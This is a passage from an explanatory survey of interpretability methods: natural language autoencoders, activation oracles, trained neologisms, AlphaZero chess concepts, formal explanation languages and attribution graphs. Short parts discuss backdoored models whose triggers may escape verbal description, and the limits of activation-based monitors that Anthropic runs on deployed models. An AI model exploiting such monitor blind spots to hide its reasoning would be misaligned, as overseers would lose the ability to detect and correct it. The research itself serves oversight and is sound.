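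Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying objection about fidelity. An NLA can't show which part of an activation led to a given sentence, whereas sparse autoencoders and similar tools use simple arithmetic on activations, which leaves less room for invention. Their main reply is that the verbalizer receives a single activation and not the whole text, so they suspect it is less able to put clues together than the target model would be if asked what it had been thinking. They add that simple tools may miss information that a model stores in more complicated ways, which an NLA might be able to recover.

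Some information in a model's activations may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger, but it may be unable to describe that trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and say it hasn't seemed to hinder their audits so far. But a successful audit doesn't show what the descriptions left out. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the score doesn't indicate whether that 30% is noise or information that determines the model's answer.

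In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on three facts it might use when predicting text but is bad at stating: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked about each fact in 32 ways, giving the model either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its activations on that text. For almost every phrasing, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. So a verbalizer can sometimes express what the model fails to say when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, read the text itself and was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input.

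A description can also lack information for reasons unrelated to language. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, a simple decoder could recover certain facts from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time, though they were ordinary facts that anyone could express in a word. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three causes for such gaps: the activation may not contain the information, mentioning it may not help reconstruction, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report it. They suspect that activations don't contain information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Their NLAs hardly improved at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, however they changed the training. This fits with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that NLA descriptions didn't help a strong reader predict the effects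 of changed prompts.

An NLA describes what a single activation contains. It currently can't show how the target model combines information across layers or what procedure the model follows. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, a description might mention a sum that ends in 5, but the two parallel paths that produced the sum would need a different kind of explanation.

### Asking questions about an activation

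An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and writes an answer. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle is the target model with a small trained adjustment to its weights. It learns from questions with known answers. These are questions about the contents of a hidden prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activation.

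The advantage is that users can ask about what interests them. An engineer could ask the loan model's oracle whether the applicant's postcode made approval less likely, while an NLA might describe only the layout of the form. But researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, and they can't be sure it will answer other questions correctly. The oracle can also guess from the question. If somebody asks whether the postcode mattered, "yes" is a reasonable guess even for a model that can't read the activation. A description that mentions the postcode without any prompting is better evidence, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue. Such descriptions can also reveal things that researchers probably wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as Claude's belief that an English-speaking user was Russian.

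They trained their own oracles from Opus 4.6 and ran into both problems. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. These oracles learned from one narrow set of questions, so better training might help.

Oracles that started from an NLA's verbalizer did better than ones that started from Opus 4.6, which suggests that the verbalizer had learned something general about reading activations. But more NLA training did not always help. Training the model to reproduce the words that came before an activation was simpler, often worked just as well, and used fewer resources. After a lot of this simpler training, though, some oracles ignored the question and recited the preceding text instead.

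### Making descriptions more reliable

Penalising false claims during training can reduce them. Bazzani and Mossing continued training their NLAs for 50 rounds with an LLM judge that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the NLAs got only slightly worse in other respects. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, heavily qualified sentences, which are harder to prove wrong. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a similar improvement for names in one larger Qwen model, using a reward that only checks whether a name appears in the text. Both methods can correct only claims that can be checked against the text, so they may leave false claims about the model's reasoning uncorrected.

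Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. Together with the judge, these changes improved most of their scores. All the scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds, but some then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One that fell measured how often a description named a plausible method for a maths problem that the target had solved without writing anything down. Further training may replace words that help an auditor with words that help the reconstructor.

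Dingeto proposes changing the target instead, by adding a second goal to its training so that a simple decoder can always read from its activations certain facts that developers chose in advance. Users can then check an NLA's claims about those facts against the decoder. In a small language model, the decoder scored 0.96 at separating true claims from false ones, compared with 0.82 without the extra training (0.5 is chance). The method works only for the chosen facts, so it wouldn't have caught the Russian answers.

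The amount of output required is another limit. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description could cover many positions. This made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one point in the text. But it made invented facts easier to find, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the passage that contained them.

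Anthropic relies on this kind of tool more than it used to. Lindsey explains that its interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is one approach that has proved workable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on it on deployed models. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

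## New words for concepts that people lack

A natural language autoencoder writes ordinary English, so it has to fit whatever an activation represents into existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words aren't enough. People and models divide the world into different concepts, they argue, so a familiar word can give people the wrong idea of what a model is doing. They propose neologisms, or new words, for human concepts that models lack and for model concepts that people lack.

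One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single number inside a language model that OpenAI found in 2017. It tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and OpenAI named it after the human concept. The number must sometimes differ from human judgement, but the name "sentiment" gives readers no reason to look for those cases. An unfamiliar name would remind them that they don't yet know exactly what the number measures.

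A new word also needs a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact positions of the chairs around a table, because people would rarely need it, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys little. "Doomscroll" is specific enough to be informative and common enough to be worth learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want explanations of models to aim for this middle level, between an account of every calculation and a record of inputs and outputs. Words are also easier to combine than longer descriptions. "House" fits into "houseboat" and "courthouse", but a paragraph describing a house would be hard to use that way.

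### Do models have concepts that people lack?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume, without trying to prove it, that models and people have different concepts. Chess is a good place to test this assumption because people have a large vocabulary for the game and computers play it better than any person.

Evidence is mixed on whether models use concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. It found that human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the network's early layers with up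 to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may encode concepts that people lack, or they may just discard information that is no longer needed for choosing a move.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) fed AlphaZero positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent patterns in its activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. Two other late layers showed almost no difference. This suggests that the two sets of patterns largely overlap but that AlphaZero's games produce some that human games don't, although an extra pattern in the activations isn't necessarily a concept.

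Some people expect the remaining gap to close as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect it to widen once models surpass people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such models can. Chess gives some support to both forecasts.

### How to train a new word

A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and looks it up whenever the token appears. Adding a word takes four steps:

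1. Researchers add a token to the vocabulary and give it a copy of an existing word's vector, such as the one for "ensure".
2. They use the new word in ordinary prompts, for example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu. Ensure* that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words." The asterisk marks the new word.
3. They pair each prompt with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that doesn't.
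4. The training algorithm adjusts the new vector to favour the chosen responses. It leaves the rest of the model frozen.

Let g<sub>c</sub> be the increase in the log-probability of the chosen response since training began, and g<sub>r</sub> the increase for the rejected one. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(g<sub>c</sub> − g<sub>r</sub>)) − log σ(βg<sub>c</sub>)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2. At the start, both increases are zero and L is 1.39. If g<sub>c</sub> rises to 5 and g<sub>r</sub> falls to −5, L drops to 0.44.

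The first term depends only on the difference between g<sub>c</sub> and g<sub>r</sub>, so it would be just as low if g<sub>c</sub> were −5 and g<sub>r</sub> were −15, even though both responses would have become less likely. In early experiments both responses did become less likely, and the model's writing deteriorated. The second term prevents this by raising L to 1.44 in that case.

Because the rest of the model doesn't change, it responds to any prompt without the new word exactly as it did before.

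### Length, variety and "good"

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Their first word was meant to make Gemma keep its responses to 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. They had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer 700 instructions and revise its answers until the length was right. The revised answers were the chosen responses, and Gemini's first attempts were the rejected ones. On new instructions, none of Gemma's responses met either limit when the prompt used the ordinary word "ensure", but many more did when it used the new word.

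A second word asked for variety. To train it, Gemini answered each instruction several times, seeing its earlier answers and trying to give a different one. The test was a guessing game in which one number from 1 to 9 is correct. A player who guesses at random finds it within n guesses with probability

P = 1 − (8/9)<sup>n</sup>

This chance is 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Default Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances. The published comparison is only with default Gemma, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary request for variety would have helped too.

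The third word carried a concept in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. Its highest-rated answers became the chosen responses and its lowest-rated ones the rejected responses, so the new word stood for the quality of answers that Gemma rates highly. When researchers asked for "extremely good*" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good*" ones. The difference is modest, but Gemma gives most answers a 4.

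One request for an "extremely not good*" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, and it marked down answers that disputed the premise of a question, even when the premise was wrong. A person who read "Gemma thinks this answer is good" in the ordinary sense would not expect these ratings, which supports the claim that existing words can mislead. But after looking at the ratings, the researchers explained Gemma's preference in ordinary English.

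### Asking a model to define its word

In the follow-up paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, and then asked it what the words meant. The model had seen no definitions in training, only prompts that used each word and responses that showed the concept. One of the model's descriptions of the word that produced wrong answers was "like a digital shrug".

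Such a description could be invented, so the researchers tested it by substitution, which they call plug-in evaluation. They put the definition in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the intended change it produced:

gap closed = (x − x<sub>base</sub>) / (x<sub>training</sub> − x<sub>base</sub>)

Here x is the score with the definition, x<sub>base</sub> is the model's usual score and x<sub>training</sub> is the score of the training examples.

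For the long definitions, Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into a single instruction. For the short definitions, Gemma listed synonyms.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
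| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, except for the one about using "like". But a definition can pass this test and still be a poor description. For example, the training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors, while the long definition included, among other things, an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. It scored 127% because such replies are certainly wrong. The test measures whether a definition has the right effect, much as the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder measures whether a text recovers an activation.

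Gemini may also have contributed to the long definitions. Gemma's answers to the questionnaire often demonstrated the concept as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected the habit of saying "like" from its use in those answers. An outside observer could do this even if Gemma had no knowledge of its own behaviour.

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that work as synonyms for models but look unrelated to people. When asked for synonyms of the new word it had learned for one-sentence answers, Gemma produced "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

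Gemma falsely explained the one-sentence word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". This etymology still led to a synonym with a real effect, so a model can give a useful clue to its behaviour without giving a true account of it. Intuitive synonyms could also fail, as when "detailed", offered for the long-answer word, made responses slightly shorter.

The starting vectors may explain some of the odd synonyms. The words for flattery, for wrong answers and for using "like" all began as copies of "single". Their synonyms included "unique", "tiny" and "solitary", which are close in meaning to "single" and mostly had little effect. In these cases, Gemma may have been describing what remained of the starting word rather than a strange concept of its own.

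Other research also finds that models describe learned vectors imperfectly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) trained strings of vectors to act as a prompt. Replacing each vector with the nearest existing token gave mostly uninterpretable text. Asking the model to put the vectors into words worked much better, but the model often answered with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".

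### Teaching chess concepts without words

These experiments show that models can use new words, but not whether people can learn a model's concepts. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero and four current or former world chess champions. They did not name or define any of the concepts.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. They looked for a vector v that satisfied

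v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> > v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t

where z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activation t moves into the chosen continuation and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> the activation at the same point in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The method also favours vectors that use few entries. Such a vector stands for something that is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

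Most of these vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They found other positions that fitted the vector and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. They then tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better, which removed a further 27.1%.

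About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A candidate counts as "novel" here if it is poorly represented in a sample of grandmaster games, so some players may already know it.

In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero withdrew its queen and began moving its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. In another position, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later.

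Each grandmaster first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
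| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call the gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any scores that fit these counts. The gain could still be significant, but it is much less certain than reported.

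The study also had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. After an hour or more with AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unexpected ideas. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and with only four per concept, a couple of easier ones in the second set would noticeably raise the scores.

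The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did have a comparison. That version learned faster from positions that fitted a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But the concept positions also made it better at random positions, so some of what it learned was general. To separate learning a concept from general improvement in people, researchers could test grandmasters on puzzles from concepts they hadn't studied.

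Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, nobody has put them into words very well. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the queen example roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. They say it isn't clear what the puzzles for the concept in the bishop example have in common as AlphaZero processes them. One grandmaster still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four after studying that concept. So people may be able to learn part of a concept from examples before anyone can define it, although two puzzles are very weak evidence.

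### Would existing words be enough?

The most obvious objection to new words is that sentences can already describe new things. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that any concept may be describable, but say the description could be too long to be practical. Many of the discovered chess ideas combine familiar principles in unfamiliar ways, and sentences are good at expressing such combinations.

The seven concepts in the follow-up study didn't need new words, since the researchers created the training examples with plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with the instructions behind them in a separate test on the model Mistral 7B. For short answers, the two were practically equal, closing 95.5% and 94.8% of the gap. For answers suited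 to young children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against 69.2% for the word.

Combining the two words also worked badly. When a prompt included both, the score for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%. Gemma's words combined better when their training included more varied prompts.

But some new words are useful because they control the model more precisely, not because people lacked the concept. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained similar vectors for individual behaviours, along with a special token meaning "and". The vectors controlled models better than written instructions did, and adding instructions improved the results further. Gemma 2B's failure to respect length limits also shows that a model may not follow a clear sentence.

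A new word is most justified when a concept has no good description. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for responses to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual response. With the new word, Gemma produced such a response 67% of the time, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, however, the examples worked better, with a success rate of 92% compared with 74%. People can state what the Gemini word means, but they couldn't use that description to recognise such a response by reading it.

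### Naming a concept and understanding it

People may not understand a word even if it can be used to control a model. Suppose the bank's loan model is a language model that declines applications showing some pattern nobody has named. Engineers could train a new word, "glim", to stand for this pattern and tell the model to ignore glim. But an applicant who heard that the bank had declined her because of glim still wouldn't understand why. She would need to see applications with and without the pattern, as the grandmasters saw puzzles, until she could predict which ones the model would decline.

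Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't make them understand it, and that learners do best with concepts just beyond what they already know. They also say that new words don't solve the problem of fidelity. They count a word as a success if it helps people communicate something useful, such as a request for answers that are "good*" but short. Neither they nor Park and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's behaviour from a new word.

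The amount of training required is another obstacle. Each word in the follow-up study needed 2,100 training examples. Park and colleagues adjusted only 4,096 numbers per word, compared with 3.4 million for a standard way of retraining the model. One pass through about 1,000 examples still took 50 minutes, compared with 80 for the standard method. Larger models can sometimes use examples in the prompt instead of training. With ten examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap on average across five concepts, while Gemma 3 4B closed 46%.

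People, by contrast, have to learn and remember every word, and new concepts slowed readers down in Lage and colleagues' experiments. The vocabulary would also need maintenance. A trained vector is specific to one model, so engineers who replaced the bank's model would have to train "glim" again and check that it still picked out the same applications.

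## What each format can express

A new word can make an explanation shorter, and so can a different format, as when a chess player draws a position instead of describing it. A format's expressive power depends on which of a model's behaviours it can express exactly and how long the explanation has to be. Length matters because nobody can read a million-line explanation, even if it is exact.

### One loan model in four formats

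Suppose the bank tries out a very simple model with three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a stable job (J), owns a home (H) and has paid back an earlier loan (P). Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so there are only eight possible applications. The model approves an application if at least two of the answers are yes. Four formats can state this exactly:

| Format | Explanation |
|---|---|
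| Weighted sum | Approve if J + H + P ≥ 2. |
| Decision tree | Ask about J, then H. If both are yes, approve. If both are no, decline. If they differ, ask about P: approve if yes, decline if no. |
| Rule list | 1. If J and H, approve. 2. If J and P, approve. 3. If H and P, approve. 4. Otherwise, decline. |
| Sentence | "The model approves applicants who meet at least two of the three conditions." |

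The tree has six end points, or leaves, when drawn out. The weighted sum is the shortest of the four, and here every weight happens to be 1.

Now suppose the model approves an application when an odd number of the answers (one or three) are yes. A sensible bank wouldn't use this rule, but it is a good test because changing any one answer always changes the decision. A weighted sum can't express this rule with any weights and threshold.

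To see why, take the four applicants who have not paid back an earlier loan. The model approves the one with only a job and the one with only a home. It declines the one with both and the one with neither. If a job is worth a points and a home b points, the two approved applicants score a + b between them, and so do the two declined ones:

a + b = (a + b) + 0

If both approved applicants reached the threshold t, their total would be at least 2t. If both declined applicants fell short of it, their total would be less than 2t. The totals are equal, so any weighted sum gets at least one of these four applicants wrong. The same argument applies to the four applicants who have paid back a loan, which makes at least two mistakes in all. The best possible score is six out of eight, and J + H − P ≥ 1 achieves it:

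| J | H | P | Odd rule | J + H − P | Weighted sum's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | decline | 0 | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | approve | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | approve | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | −1 | decline (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | decline | 2 | approve (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | decline | 0 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | decline | 0 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | 1 | approve |

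A decision tree can state the odd rule, but it needs eight leaves. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so no branch can stop before it has asked all three questions. With more inputs, the differences in length become enormous:

| Format | At least 2 of 3 | Odd number of 3 | At least 6 of 10 | Odd number of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 weights | impossible | 10 weights | impossible |
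| Decision tree | 6 leaves | 8 leaves | 462 leaves | 1,024 leaves |
| Rule list (one rule per way to be approved) | 3 rules | 4 rules | 210 rules | 512 rules |
| Sentence | 1 sentence | 1 sentence | 1 sentence | 1 sentence |

There are 256 possible models with three yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and weighted sums can express only 104 of them. Trees and rule lists can express them all, though the result is sometimes too long for people to understand.

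The sentence stays short because English has the word "odd". A program can be just as short if its language can calculate remainders: approve if (J + H + P) mod 2 = 1. Even a weighted sum can state the odd rule if it may also use products of the inputs:

J + H + P − 2JH − 2JP − 2HP + 4JHP

This equals 1 when an odd number of answers are yes and 0 otherwise. So a format's expressive power depends on which operations and words it allows, and both programs and weighted sums can be strong or weak.

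### Reasons that settle a decision

An applicant usually wants an explanation of one decision, not of the whole model. One exact kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the decision whatever the other answers are. Under the at-least-two rule, "stable job and owns a home" is a sufficient reason for approving someone who has both, because the earlier loan can't change the result. Under the odd rule, a sufficient reason must include all three answers.

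A sufficient reason can have no unnecessary parts and still not be the shortest one. For example, a model might approve anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone with both a job and a home. For an applicant who has all three, "job and home" is a sufficient reason that needs both parts, but "guarantor" is also sufficient and is shorter.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard it is for a computer to answer questions like these. They compared perceptrons (weighted sums with a threshold), simple neural networks, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

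| Question | Decision diagrams | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | NP-complete | fast | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| If some answers are blank, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

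"Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A yes answer to an NP-complete question has a short proof that is easy to check but may be hard to find, and so does a no answer to a coNP-complete question. Computer scientists generally believe that Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete questions are harder than either, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

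Barceló and colleagues count one class of models as more interpretable than another on a given question if the question falls into an easier category for that class. By this standard, decision diagrams are more interpretable than neural networks on every question, and weighted sums are more interpretable than neural networks on every question except counting. Whether decision diagrams or weighted sums are more interpretable depends on the question. To find the shortest sufficient reason in a weighted sum, a computer can sort the applicant's answers by how strongly each supports the decision, then take them in order until the remaining answers can't overturn it. This method doesn't work for a tree. If the tree asks about the job and the home before the guarantor, the path to approval is "job and home", which doesn't reveal the shorter reason.

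They also found that the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder to find in a network with 36 layers than in one with 6. This result applies to networks whose weights have limited precision, and it depends on a standard type of assumption in this field.

These are worst-case results about computers. A weighted sum with 10,000 weights is in the "fast" column for three of the four questions, but no one could understand it by reading it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they say their ranking depends on the questions they chose. Still, the results limit what any tool can guarantee a reader. Accepting approximate answers doesn't always make the problem easier. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on explanations that describe what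 would have changed a decision, and reports that these are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), computing reasons for a neural network's decision also remains hard when a reason only has to guarantee the decision with high probability.

### A language for exact questions

Instead of writing a separate program for each kind of explanation, researchers can design a language in which people put questions to a model. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, proposed one called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). It works with partly completed applications, where ⊥ marks a blank. Besides the usual machinery of logic, it has only two basic statements:

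- Pos(x): x is a complete application, and the model approves it.
- x ⊆ y: y agrees with x wherever x is filled in. For example, (1, 1, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 1, 0).

The definition of a sufficient reason then takes one line:

SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

In words, the condition is that x has no blanks, y is part of x, and every complete application z that agrees with y gets the same decision as x. If x is (1, 1, 0) and y is (1, 1, ⊥), the condition is true under the at-least-two rule and false under the odd rule.

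FOIL can also express questions about the whole model, such as whether any two applicants who differ only in protected characteristics, like age or marital status, get different decisions. If postcode had been on the protected list, this question would have exposed the bank's original loan model without anyone having to guess which applications to resubmit.

Arenas and colleagues argue that a logical language such as FOIL has an advantage over many explanation methods because its statements have one clear meaning and its answers are provably true of the model. That guarantee covers only inputs and outputs, because FOIL can't refer to anything inside a model. Each answer also covers only what was asked, so a correct answer about marital status reveals nothing about postcodes.

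Some FOIL questions are hard to answer even on decision trees. One asks whether a partly completed application can be filled in so that the model approves it and would still approve it after any single change. Under the at-least-two rule, only an applicant with three yeses meets this condition, and under the odd rule nobody does. For large trees, the question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Simpler questions were quick to answer in tests by Arenas and colleagues, who ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with up to 350 inputs and 1,000 leaves. None took more than 2.5 seconds on an ordinary computer.

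FOIL can't express counting, so it can't express SHAP scores, a popular way of dividing responsibility for a decision among the inputs. A SHAP score measures how much the expected output changes when an input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. Scores like these leave out a lot of information about how a rule behaves. For example, suppose an applicant has three yeses and all eight possible applications are equally common. The at-least-two rule and the odd rule each approve half of all applications and treat the three inputs alike, so each input gets a score of 1/6 under either rule. Yet if this applicant lost her job, she would still get the loan under the at-least-two rule but not under the odd rule.

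A less obvious gap is the shortest sufficient reason. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that no FOIL formula can define it, even for decision trees. The proof uses a model that approves an application if every answer in one group is yes, or every answer in another group is. When the groups are the same size, each is a shortest sufficient reason for an applicant who answered yes to everything. If the second group has one more question, it is no longer a shortest sufficient reason. But a formula has a fixed number of nested "for every" and "there is" clauses, so it can't distinguish these two cases when the groups are large enough.

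Their new language, ExplAIner, adds a way to compare how many answers two applications have filled in, and restricts how formulas can combine. It can express shortest sufficient reasons, and a computer can answer any given question with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a standard program for solving logical puzzles. This guarantee applies to models, such as decision trees, for which it is easy to check whether every way of filling in the blanks leads to the same decision. For neural networks, that check is the coNP-complete question in the table above.

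Other query languages can refer to a network's internal parts. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) discusses two that treat a neural network as a graph of weighted connections. *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) shows that one of them can express SHAP scores, as well as queries about what a single neuron computes.

### Features of an activation

A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so even a short prompt has far more possible variations than anyone could check. Formats for explaining language models therefore mostly describe what happens inside the model on particular inputs.

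The simplest starts from an activation and breaks it into parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, apparently because models need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

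Here d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> are directions from the dictionary, f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are their strengths, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. If the bank's loan model were a language model, the explanation might be a list such as "postcodes: 2.1; refusals: 0.8".

A list of active features doesn't show where the features came from or whether the model uses them later. It also doesn't show how they are connected, a weakness that was apparent in the audit for a hidden motive. The list for one activation can be short, but it is drawn from a dictionary that can contain millions of entries. A reader has to learn what each listed feature stands for, usually from a label and some examples of text where the feature is active.

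Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. In their tests on open models, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reading neurons requires no trained dictionary, but readers would still face a list of labelled parts.

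### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph adds the connections. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the version that Anthropic used to study how Claude adds 36 and 59. This version uses a transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, while a transcoder learns to imitate what one part of a layer does to them.

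The researchers put the transcoder's features in place of that part of the model. They hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, as it was for one particular prompt. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

effect = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A feature with a strength of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the later feature. The graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt and each likely output, and an arrow for each effect. It also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These have no incoming arrows because the method can't explain them.

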